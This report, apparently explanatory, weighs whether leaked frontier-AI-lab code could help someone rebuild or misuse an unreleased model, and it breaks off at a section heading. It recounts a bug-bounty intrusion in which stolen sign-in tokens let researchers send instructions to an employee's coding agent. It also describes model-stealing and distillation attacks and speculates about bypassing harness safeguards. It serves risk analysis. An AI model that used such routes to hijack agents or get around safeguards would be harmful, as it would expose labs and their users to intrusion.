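# Could leaked code from a frontier AI lab help bad actors build or misuse an unreleased model?

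## What does a frontier lab's code contain, and what does it leave out?

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They keep most of their source code private, along with some of their models. A code leak makes a lab's private code available to outsiders, whether through an accident, a break-in or an insider's help, and several labs had one in 2026. The worry is that someone might use the code to build or misuse an unreleased model. How justified that worry is depends on what the code contains, and a good part of an AI system is not code.

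The model itself is a very large set of numbers, up to trillions of them, known as the model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Programmers don't write the weights; a training run produces them by repeatedly adjusting each number until the model predicts its training data well. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) sorts the parts of a model into code, data and documentation. It counts the weights as data and the architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation, as code. The paper makes this distinction because open-source licences suit software but fit weights badly. The distinction matters at least as much for theft, because someone with the full architecture but no weights can start the model up but will get gibberish.

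### Code and everything else

A lab's code falls into roughly seven kinds. Data pipelines gather text, remove duplicates and junk, and mix the rest in chosen proportions. Training code uses that data and computing power to produce the model's weights. Configuration files hold the settings for a particular run, such as model size. Tests score the model during and after training. Serving software loads the finished weights onto chips and answers users' requests. Agent tooling, also called a harness, lets the model use tools, keep track of a long task and act on a computer. Safeguards, which are meant to stop misuse, are only partly code. Filters, account checks, monitoring and permission systems are software, but a model's tendency to refuse certain requests comes from training and is stored in the weights.

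A lab's code does not include the weights, the training data, the computing hardware or what the staff know. Know-how is the hardest of these to separate from the code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that the same training recipe can exist at once in code, in internal documents and in its developers' heads. Some methods can be passed on in a few sentences, while others take tens of thousands of lines. A repository may therefore hold all, some or hardly any of a lab's algorithmic secrets (the unpublished methods that get a better model from the same computing power).

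How a lab stores its code affects how much a single leak can expose. Much of OpenAI's code sat in a monorepo, one repository for most of the company, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), a Romanian summary of a Reuters investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* (2026), which covers the same story, reports that anyone at the company with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects. Some research documentation was also available through GitHub and Slack. According to Mediafax, OpenAI replied that its most sensitive projects sit in separate systems with restricted access, and that the shared repository holds neither the weights nor all of the critical information. Outsiders cannot check this, but at least the claim about the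 weights is plausible, because weights are enormous files that engineers normally keep in separate storage.

### One model from data to product

Frontier labs do not publish their pipelines, so the clearest view comes from Olmo 3, a family of smaller language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released nearly everything, including the data, code, training logs, and both intermediate and final weights. The largest version has 32 billion weights, well short of the frontier, and a frontier lab's pipeline will differ in scale and in many details.

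The team started with about 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of cleaned text from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and similar sources. It used one code base to process the data, another to remove duplicates and a third for the recipes that set how much of each source went into the training mix of about 6 trillion tokens. Someone with a copy of those tools would not have the text, but would learn from the recipes which sources to look for and in what proportions.

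In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. The 32-billion-parameter version was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, for about 9.5 days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips and then for another 35 days on 1,024. The main settings for such a run would fit on a page. They include the peak learning rate, roughly the size of the step that each adjustment takes, which was 0.0006, and the batch size, which was 8 million tokens. The team halved both for the 7-billion-parameter version. Ettinger and colleagues call it unintuitive that the larger model used the higher learning rate. An outsider could gain this sort of detail from a configuration file, and the value that worked at a given size is harder to find than a textbook explanation of what a learning rate is.

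Two shorter stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens with extra mathematics and code, the other on long documents. Post-training then turned the text predictor into a model that works through problems and answers questions. The model imitated worked examples, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory behind post-training is less developed, so they ran the steps repeatedly with different settings and kept what worked. For the worked examples alone, they tried four learning rates in parallel, on 256 chips each. They also lost at least a day of the last reinforcement learning run to instability. The finished code records the settings they chose, but much less about how they recognised a run that was going wrong.

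The team ran tests throughout this process. It designed its test suite so that results from small models could guide decisions about the big one, and it used a separate tool to keep test questions out of the training data. The work from the start of training to the evaluation of the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million, excluding the cost of the earlier research on smaller models that produced the training recipe.

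The Olmo team's release centres on models that anyone can download and run. A commercial lab also builds a product, including serving software to run the weights, safeguards to screen inputs and outputs, and agent tooling. The best public view of agent tooling comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose source Anthropic published by mistake in March 2026. AI Central's *Anthropic Goes Open Source* (2026) describes a central coordinator that splits a request into tasks, hands them to sub-agents with their own tool permissions, and checks and merges the results. The files also contained a layered memory for long sessions and 44 feature flags (switches that turn functions on or off), about 20 of which controlled features Anthropic had built but not yet shipped. All of this is software around a model, which stays on a server elsewhere.

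### What "unreleased" covers

An unreleased model is one that only a lab, and sometimes a few chosen partners, can use. In March 2026, OpenAI had a model codenamed Spud that had finished pretraining, while Anthropic was already testing Claude Mythos with select customers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). A lab can also announce a model before giving anyone access. The newsletter writer thezvi complained in *AI #192* in October 2026 that Google had done this with Gemini 4 Carbon. Other models serve only the lab's own staff. A half-trained model is worth less to a thief than a finished one, and a model shared with outside partners has more points of access.

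In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the models in its labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free (The Decoder, *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models*). But on 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026, in Axios) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, and sources described those models as far more powerful than anything either company has made public. Some people at the labs and in the wider research community want to keep future frontier models internal, while others question whether to train new ones at all.

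Mills's sources are anonymous and her article gives no test scores, so the size of the gap is unknown. Some of the insiders also want the companies to stop training, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. Still, neither company disputes the gap in the replies Mills quotes, and Anthropic's spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Public evidence also suggests a gap, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. If labs do hold back stronger models, and for longer, a thief has more to gain from getting access to one.

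### Three routes from a leak to harm

One route is to use the leaked training code, settings and data recipes to train a model close to the original. Whoever tries this has to supply the data, chips and people.

Leaked code could also help someone gain access to the unreleased model itself. Code can contain credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that let a person or program into a system), and it can show how the lab's internal network is laid out. An intruder who gets in might copy the weights or send requests to the model, possibly without the safeguards that surround a public product.

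The remaining route is to use the leaked agent tooling, or what the code reveals about safeguards, to make better use of models that are already available instead of the unreleased one. These are either public products or open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. This route requires the least beyond the code itself.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen weight file is usable at once, whereas a stolen method is usable only by someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to rebuild the model, though a thief without these could sell the method to someone who has them. Stealing and rebuilding can also overlap, as in distillation, where someone with only user access to a model collects its answers and trains another model on them to make a partial copy.

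### Who might use the code

RAND's researchers sort attackers into five levels by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The lowest level is a lone amateur with several days and up to $1,000. A major criminal group can commit ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. The leading state-backed groups can commit 100 people, a year and $10 million, and the most capable states can commit 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion to their top priorities.

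These grades measure the ability to break in. When a lab posts its code by accident, no one needs to break in, so only the ability to use the files matters. A criminal group has hacking skill and can rent some chips, but the chip time for Olmo 3 alone, a small model by frontier standards, would cost more than the whole $1 million that RAND allots to one of the group's operations. The two budgets are for different things, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale. A rival AI company may be bad at breaking in, but it owns the chips and the data, and its engineers work on the same problems and would understand the files. A capable state can steal the files and pass them to a domestic company that is able to use them.

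Insiders have little money and no computing cluster, but they have access and the know-how that the files lack. RAND puts them on the same level as criminal syndicates because robust defence against either takes a similar investment. An insider may also be working for somebody else. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, and The Indian Express reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. These are allegations, and they concern a recorder rather than code, but they show how a single case could involve an insider, a state and a would-be rival.

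### Marginal risk

A leak can look alarming and change little, if the people who exploit it could have done the same harm anyway. What counts is the marginal risk, the harm that a leak adds beyond what the same people could do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it when a developer releases a model's weights. As questions, they come to this:

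1. Who would do what harm, by what means and with what resources?
2. How much of that risk exists already, without the release?
3. What defences against it exist already?
4. What evidence is there that the release adds to the risk?
5. How easily could defenders deal with the addition?
6. What is uncertain, and what does the analysis assume?

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six are not necessarily wrong, but they do not show an added risk. In early 2024, they judged that open-weight models added little to the automated search for software flaws but considerably more to the making of fake sexual images of real people. The judgement on software flaws dates from a time when models were much weaker, so it should not be applied to 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still finds that most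 evaluations do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

Kapoor and colleagues did not apply the six questions to leaked code, as this report does. The fit is imperfect because an open-weight release provides weights but not necessarily code, whereas a code leak usually provides code without weights. In both cases, nobody can recall the copies. The baseline for judging a leak is what the same person could already do with published research, open-weight models and public products, and it changes over time. As open-weight models improve, leaked tooling and training methods may add less to what people already have. If the gap between internal and public models widens, access to an internal model becomes more valuable.

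The table sets out what each part could offer on each route, before any evidence of how much it does offer.

| Part | Rebuild the model | Gain access to the original | Better use of available models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pipelines | Sources and proportions | Where the lab stores data | Data for adapting open-weight models |
| Training code and configuration | Methods and settings | Layout of the cluster, perhaps credentials | Methods for adapting open-weight models |
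| Tests | A way to check progress | Little | A way to compare models |
| Serving software | A way to run the result | Layout of the network, perhaps credentials | Cheaper running of open-weight models |
| Agent tooling | Little | Links to internal systems | A better harness |
| Safeguard code | Little | Permission rules and monitoring | Possible ways past filters |
| Weights (not code) | What the rebuilder must produce | What the intruder is after | Already public for open-weight models |
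| Data, hardware, know-how (not code) | Needed in bulk | Mainly hacking skill | Needed in small amounts |

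## Which labs' code has been exposed, and what was within reach?

Private material from at least three AI labs came within outsiders' reach in 2026. Anthropic accidentally published some of its own files twice in one week. Security researchers broke into OpenAI's main code repository and reported the vulnerability instead of copying the code. Somebody offered code from the French lab Mistral for sale. Only the source of Claude Code is public, so anyone can check what it contains. Accounts of the other cases come from companies, intruders and unnamed insiders talking to reporters, and most of them have a stake in how serious the case looks.

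### Anthropic's unpublished drafts

The earlier of Anthropic's two leaks contained no code, as far as anyone has reported, but it revealed an unreleased model. Anthropic keeps the posts, images and documents for its website in a content management system, the software staff use to publish pages. Uploaded files were public unless staff marked them private, and anyone who knew how to request an unpublished file could get it without logging in. Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, examined the stored files for Fortune magazine and found close to 3,000 that were unpublished (Nolan, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, 2026). Anthropic closed public access to them on 26 March, after Fortune alerted the company, and blamed human error in the system's settings.

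Many of the files were leftover banners and logos. The most important was a draft post announcing Claude Mythos, which Anthropic also called Capybara. According to Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the draft that it had finished training the model, which was larger than its Opus models, expensive to run, and scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. It called Mythos "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Because of the risk from those capabilities, Anthropic planned to give early access to organisations that could use the model to strengthen their own software. When Fortune asked, the company confirmed that the model existed.

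Anthropic told Fortune that the drafts "did not involve our core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data, or security architecture". Nothing in Nolan's description contradicts this. The draft post would not have helped anyone build Mythos, because it described what the model could do, not how Anthropic had trained it. But a potential thief could learn from it which model to target, that the model was finished, and that people outside the company would have access, each of whom would be another possible way in. By 21 April unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, according to a news report cited in a letter from the Office of Rep. Latta, a US congressman.

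### The Claude Code package

On 31 March Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code through npm, a public registry from which developers install software. Programmers write a tool like this in readable files, which a build program then compresses into a compact version with short, meaningless names for users to run. Engineers use a source map, a file that links the two versions, to trace errors in the compact one back to the original. Anthropic's package contained a 59.8-megabyte source map that should have stayed inside the company. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the map pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's own cloud storage that held the complete source code. The security researcher Chaofan Shou spotted the file and announced it on X within hours.

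VentureBeat reports that the leak contained 512,000 lines of code in 1,906 files. Axios gives consistent but rounder figures of 500,000 lines in nearly 2,000 files, as does Nolan in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026), with around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files.

Anthropic said that a release had "included some internal source code" but that no sensitive customer data or credentials had been exposed. It blamed human error in packaging, "not a security breach". Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Fortune that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release checks, but Anthropic denied this.

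The code belonged to the harness. It included the permission rules, the checks that Claude Code runs on a command before executing it, the switches for unreleased features and, according to Axios, internal data on how models performed. Nolan and VentureBeat both report that the leak did not include weights, and the file sizes support this. Even Olmo 3, a small model with 32 billion weights, takes up about 64 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight, roughly a thousand times the size of the source map. Only Anthropic has said that the leak contained no credentials, but many people have since gone through the files, and at least one of them would probably have noticed a working key.

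A determined reader could already have learned much of this. Users had the compact version on their machines and could extract all the text in it, so the readable source mainly saves an attacker research time, according to VentureBeat. Outside developers had already reverse-engineered Claude Code, working out how it functioned from the finished program, and Axios reports that Anthropic had sent a takedown notice over it. According to Nolan, an early version had exposed its original code in a similar accident in February 2025, along with how it connected to Anthropic's internal systems. The March 2026 leak gave outsiders a complete and current copy, including unreleased features and programmers' warnings about past weaknesses.

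Copies spread within hours across GitHub, the main site for sharing code. OODA Loop's *Anthropic Races to Contain Leak of Code Behind Claude AI Agent* reported that by the next morning, Anthropic had used a copyright notice to force the removal of more than 8,000 copies and adaptations. This number is a poor measure of the leak's spread because GitHub removed many more repositories than Anthropic had intended. Anthropic told VentureBeat that its notice named one repository and its forks, which are copies that GitHub keeps linked to the original. That repository was itself linked to Anthropic's own public repository for Claude Code. Anthropic withdrew the notice for everything except the repository it had named, and GitHub restored the affected forks.

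By then the takedowns could achieve little. Programmers had used AI tools to rewrite Claude Code's functions in other programming languages, and those versions were spreading too. According to pete-builds (2026), a personal website that tracked the leak, the languages included Rust and Python, and the programmers rewrote the code to avoid takedowns.

The same site reports that criminals used the publicity to distribute malware and were still doing so on 3 April. It names Vidar, which steals saved passwords, and GhostSocks, which routes other people's traffic through the victim's computer. A single personal website is weak evidence for this. If the report is right, the harm fell on people looking for the code, and the criminals did not need to understand the code to cause it. In a separate attack, hours before the leak, somebody placed malicious versions of a package called axios on npm. Anyone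 who installed or updated Claude Code through npm between 00:21 and 03:29 UTC on 31 March may have picked up that malware too. VentureBeat describes this attack as unrelated to the leak.

### Claims about safeguards and replication

Paz told Fortune that direct access to Anthropic's models might be less of a concern than the non-public details the code could reveal about the company's systems, such as its internal APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. He worried that sophisticated attackers could use these details to understand how Anthropic builds and deploys its models, which could help them work around existing safeguards.

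The idea is plausible because some of Claude Code's guardrails are in the harness itself, as Nolan points out. But each step of the argument is only a possibility, and Nolan names no safeguard that anyone had used the files to bypass. It also matters which safeguards he meant. Reading the code for Claude Code's command checks, which protect the user's computer, would not help someone bypass the model's refusal to help with a weapon, which comes from its training.

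In a letter of 2 April to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, US Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, called Claude a critical part of American national security operations. "If it is replicated, we sacrifice the competitive edge," he wrote, as Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) reports. The leaked files, however, were the software around Claude. A competitor could use them to copy Claude Code's features, and both Axios and Nolan saw the commercial damage in that copying. To replicate Claude itself, a competitor would need the weights or the means to train a similar model, and nobody has reported finding either in the files.

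Gottheimer's letter also covered threats that did not depend on the leak. He urged Anthropic to stop Chinese companies such as DeepSeek from distilling its models, which requires access to the models but not to source code. He noted that a group backed by the Chinese Communist Party had already misused Claude for hacking, and he feared that Mythos would lead to more cyberattacks. For Anthropic's response, Axios printed the company's statement from two days earlier, which covered customer data and credentials but did not address replication.

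### OpenAI's monorepo

In July 2026, three researchers from the security startup Hacktron got into OpenAI's monorepo while taking part in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The monorepo holds most of OpenAI's code, not just one product like Claude Code, so an intruder could learn far more about how OpenAI makes its models.

The researchers started with OpenAI's public discussion forum, which runs on third-party software called Discourse. Users could sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, so the researchers suspected that control of the forum might give them access to other services, according to *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026). On 23 July they found a flaw in how the forum processed certain image files. A specially made image could overflow the memory that the server had set aside for it, letting an attacker run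 their own code on the server.

Making this work reliably is difficult, and Claude Opus 4.8 struggled with it. That evening Anthropic released Opus 5. The researchers ran the new model in a loop against a forum of their own, and Plumb reports it succeeded after four hours. On 25 July they used the attack on OpenAI's forum.

On the forum's server, the researchers found authentication tokens, which keep users signed in. Because of a mistake in OpenAI's sign-in system, the tokens also worked for ChatGPT and for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Some belonged to OpenAI employees. One employee had connected Codex to the company's private GitHub repositories, and the researchers could now send it instructions as if they were that employee. To prove this, they had Codex submit a pull request, a proposed change that others must approve, to add their team's name to a documentation file, and they went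 no further. Nobody accepted the change, according to the Wall Street Journal's report, carried by Mint.

The researchers got from the first flaw to the monorepo in under 72 hours. They put the cost at less than $3,000. According to TechRadar's *White hat hackers just breached OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude*, that was the total bill for model use over a two-month campaign in which the three researchers also tried the same kind of image flaw on companies including Slack, Zoom and Meta. The figure excludes their wages, but it is still far below the $1 million that RAND allots to one operation by a major criminal group. As far as the researchers know, Shopify was the only company that noticed them.

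A criminal group could not have repeated this for $3,000 without some of the same advantages. The researchers were specialists, and they had a version of Claude with fewer restrictions on hacking, which Anthropic offers to qualified security professionals. But people can buy illicit access to such accounts in online forums for as little as $800, according to the security firm ThreatDown, as reported by Mint.

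Accounts differ on how much code the researchers saw. Plumb writes that they stopped before reading OpenAI's source code, and Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that they said they neither studied nor downloaded it. According to Mint, they could read files in the monorepo, and OpenAI's review of GitHub found "limited reads" of private-repository metadata and code changes. The accounts are consistent if the researchers had full access to the files but read only a little while preparing their pull request.

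A thief would have had no reason to leave the rest alone. Plumb explains that GitHub grants access to a whole repository at a time. A company can require a second person to approve changes to a monorepo, but it cannot use GitHub's permissions to hide some folders from an account that can read others. The researchers also pointed out that people can connect services such as Slack and email to their ChatGPT and Codex accounts, so messages might have been within reach, though they did not test this. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after their report, revoked the affected tokens and paid a bounty of $6,500.

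Because the researchers avoided sensitive files, they cannot say for certain what the repository was for. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that it holds algorithmic secrets, which make the company's models faster and more efficient, but they do not think it holds the weights. OpenAI told Reuters in November (in an investigation republished by NDTV) that much of its most sensitive work is kept elsewhere, and that the monorepo lacks the weights and other critical details of its models.

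OpenAI and the insiders agree that the repository did not contain the weights, and the insiders had no obvious reason to help OpenAI on that point. Their accounts of the training methods are harder to reconcile. OpenAI has an interest in making the repository sound unimportant, and it has not said which details it considers critical. It may also be describing a different repository from the one Hacktron reached. In August, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, and its president, Greg Brockman, said they found and fixed "a number of serious issues". One of Reuters's sources says the company has restricted access to sensitive work but does not say when. The monorepo may therefore have held more in July than in November.

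An intruder in July could probably have copied many of OpenAI's training methods, perhaps not including the newest, but none of its weights. The intruder would then have had to make sense of a monorepo that Reuters's sources describe as dense and complicated. That difficulty may have deterred some attackers in the past, but AI agents can now search through that much material.

### Mistral's code on the market

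Hacktron reported its discovery to OpenAI, but code from Mistral, a lab that publishes the weights of many of its models, was on sale in September 2026. Mistral had suffered a leak that May. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, reports that the company denied a new intrusion and that the code on sale closely resembled the material from May. He links the case to a group called TeamPCP.

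Mistral's denial is plausible because a seller gains by passing off old files as new, but the company also has a reason to say there was only one breach. If the files were the same, Mistral's code was still circulating four months after it got out, and someone thought it could be sold. An offer for sale is weak evidence that anyone used the code, since buyers may be unable to run it or may not need it.

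### Messages, documents and insiders

An attacker can learn how a lab trains its models without seeing any code, since some methods can be explained in a short message between colleagues. In 2023, according to NDTV, a hacker broke into OpenAI's systems and stole information about GPT-4, one of its models. By OpenAI's account, the intruder reached only Slack channels that all staff could read. But OpenAI used to keep research documentation on Slack, and five people familiar with the company's practices said some employees feared outsiders could find crucial information there.

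Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo that year titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He was concerned that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, and he shared the memo with some board members after the intrusion. The title is deliberately provocative, and nobody has publicly tied the 2023 hacker to China. But a state with its own AI companies could benefit most from a stolen description of a training method, because it would not need the complete code.

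Anthropic had a similar intrusion in late October 2026. Cathedral, a startup that works on cyber operations for the US military and government, set out to break into the company and report what it found. Its staff tried and failed for a few days, then deployed AI agents, which got in through third-party business software in under 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer information, and Slack messages.

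Cathedral and Anthropic agree that the agents reached internal messages but dispute how much those messages revealed. Cathedral claimed access to Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models, NDTV reports. Anthropic described access to a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, and to contact information and basic account records for some customers and partners. TechRadar's account of Anthropic's response adds that Cathedral did not access source code or weights. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Cathedral sells hacking skills, so it has a reason to make the breach sound serious. Anthropic had a reason to play it down because it was preparing to list its shares on the stock market.

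Employees already have access to some of a lab's internal systems. On 13 October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer in the hidden-recorder case. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. These are allegations, and Alfozan's lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

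None of the reported allegations concerns code. But an OpenAI engineer who had access to the monorepo and wanted training methods would not have needed a recorder to get them. Insider theft does happen. In January a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China.

### What came within reach in each case

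In the table, "reached" means someone without permission could open at least some of the material, whether or not they kept a copy. "Unknown" means the accounts above are not enough to tell whether anyone could. Most "not reached" entries are based on the company's own statements.

| Case | Code | Documents and messages | Credentials | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Slack, 2023 | Not reached, according to OpenAI | Reached, including details of GPT-4 | Unknown | Not reached, according to OpenAI |
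| Anthropic's draft posts, March 2026 | Not reached, according to Anthropic | Reached | Unknown | Not reached, according to Anthropic |
| Claude Code package, March 2026 | Reached: the full agent tooling, now public | Reached in part: data on model performance | Not reached, according to Anthropic | Not reached |
| Mistral, May 2026 | Reached, and apparently on sale in September | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
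| OpenAI's monorepo, July 2026 | Reached, with "limited reads" according to OpenAI | Reached in the repository; unknown for Slack and email | Reached: employees' sign-in tokens | Not reached, according to OpenAI and insiders |
| Cathedral and Anthropic, October 2026 | Not reached | Reached; the two sides dispute how sensitive | Unknown | Not reached |
| Alfozan and OpenAI, October 2026 (alleged) | Unknown | Reached: documents on executives' travel | Unknown | Unknown |

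## Can the model be rebuilt from its code?

Rebuilding a model could mean recovering the original weights or training a new model that performs about as well. Leaked code cannot give anyone the original weights, but it can help someone train a comparable model, though only if they already have most of the other things a lab needs.

### Why code does not yield the weights

Training code sets out how to adjust a model's weights, but the training data determines which way each adjustment goes. The main training run for the larger Olmo 3 model processed 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of 8 million, adjusting the weights after each batch, nearly 700,000 times in all. Someone who has the code but not the data cannot repeat those adjustments, and there is no known way to find the final weights without doing the computation.

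Even the lab would struggle to get the same weights twice from the same code and data. Each training run starts from random numbers and takes its data in a shuffled order. Thousands of chips also add up their results in an order that can vary slightly, which changes the rounding. Two runs therefore normally produce different weights, although the two models perform about equally well.

The weights are also far too big to go unnoticed in a code repository. Mistral (2026) reports that its largest model, Mistral Large 4, has 1.05 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 2.1 terabytes.

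Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training one. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained the model on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips over roughly two months. Compressed versions run on four to eight chips, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. Somebody with the weights could therefore run the model on a single server, but rebuilding it from the code alone would take a data centre.

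Code can reveal a model's design, including the number of layers, the size of each layer, the training settings and how many parameters the model uses for each token. Mistral Large 4, for example, uses only 52 billion of its 1.05 trillion parameters per token, so running it takes much less computation than its full size suggests. Mistral publishes such figures, but most frontier labs keep theirs secret, so a configuration file from one of those labs would interest competitors.

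Outsiders have worked out some of these details without any code. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used ordinary paid access to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. That layer turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. The attack also revealed the hidden dimension, which is how many numbers a model uses to represent each token (1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage). For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers recovered the hidden dimension and estimated that recovering the whole last layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

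A leaked configuration file would show the hidden dimension but not the layer that Carlini and colleagues extracted. Their attack did not recover the rest of the model. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) mentions other isolated parts that researchers had stolen by then, such as prompts and the decoding algorithm, which picks the next word from the scores. The paper also studies how to copy an entire model through queries, but in theory and for much simpler models, of a kind that dates back to 1951. Someone who knew every dimension of a modern model would still have to fill in about a trillion numbers.

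### The data

A builder still has to supply data, chips and people, and leaked code probably helps most with the data. Anyone can collect public web pages, and the lab's filters and recipes would spare the builder much trial and error in cleaning and mixing them. Text that the lab licensed or paid experts to write is harder to replace. So is text that the lab generated with its own models, because even with the lab's scripts, the builder would need a similarly strong model to produce it.

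Distillation can fill part of this gap. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites Anthropic's claim that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But no one can distill an unreleased model without access to it.

Reinforcement learning may be an exception to the rule that code comes without data. It needs tasks for the model to attempt and a way to grade the attempts, and for programming tasks both can be software. They are also valuable. Mistral reported that Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at the command line, rose from 28% to 41% during three weeks of continued reinforcement learning between the model's preview and the release of its weights in October 2026. If a lab keeps its tasks and graders in the same repository as its other code, a leak would expose them too. None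 of the public accounts of OpenAI's monorepo mentions such tasks or graders.

### The cost of the final run

Chips are the hardest requirement to get around. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Denain and Wu convert it into money as follows:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

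Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. The rest is lost, for example while the chip waits for data from memory or other chips.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In September 2026 it was still the largest training run on Epoch's public record. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so at about 40% utilisation it does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that rate, the run would take 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 350 million chip-hours, which would cost $700 million at $2 per chip-hour. The run would take 40 years on 1,000 chips or 145 days on 100,000.

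If the stolen methods cut the computation needed to a third, the cost would drop to about $230 million, but 1,000 chips would still need 13 years. Starting such a run would not be sensible, because someone who waited a few years for better chips and methods would finish sooner. Epoch AI uses the same reasoning to estimate how long a training run can usefully last.

Different assumptions change the result, but not enough for a small group to manage such a run. Epoch AI's own estimate for Grok 4 is lower, at 246 million H100-hours and $490 million, but that would still take 28 years on 1,000 chips. The estimate implies that each chip ran at well over half its peak speed. Epoch warns that its figures rest largely on vague public statements from xAI.

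Denain and Wu are more pessimistic about efficiency. They assume that H800 chips run at 15% to 35% utilisation for the main part of training and cost $1.50 to $3 each per hour. The H800 matches the H100's peak speed but has slower memory and slower links between chips. On these assumptions, a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost between $600 million and $2.8 billion. A first-time builder would probably pay towards the upper end of that range, because keeping tens of thousands of chips busy takes specialised skill.

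Other well-known models needed less training compute. Epoch AI puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, at 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on Anthropic's comment that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It puts the larger Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but labels that estimate speculative. The table applies the assumptions of the Grok 4 example to all of them. The last row is a hypothetical run five times the size of Grok 4's, because Epoch finds that the training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020.

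| Final training run | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | On 1,000 H100s | On 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 24 million | $47 million | 2.7 years | 10 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 104 million | $210 million | 12 years | 43 days |
| Grok 4, with a threefold efficiency gain | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 116 million | $230 million | 13 years | 48 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | $700 million | 40 years | 145 days |
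| Five times Grok 4 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 billion | $3.5 billion | 198 years | 2 years |

No lab has published the training compute of its strongest unreleased model, so outsiders cannot tell which row of the table comes closest. A model that insiders describe as far more powerful than anything public is unlikely to belong near the top. Matching Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be cheap by comparison but of little use, because the open-weight models of late 2026 have very probably overtaken it.

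### What the final run leaves out

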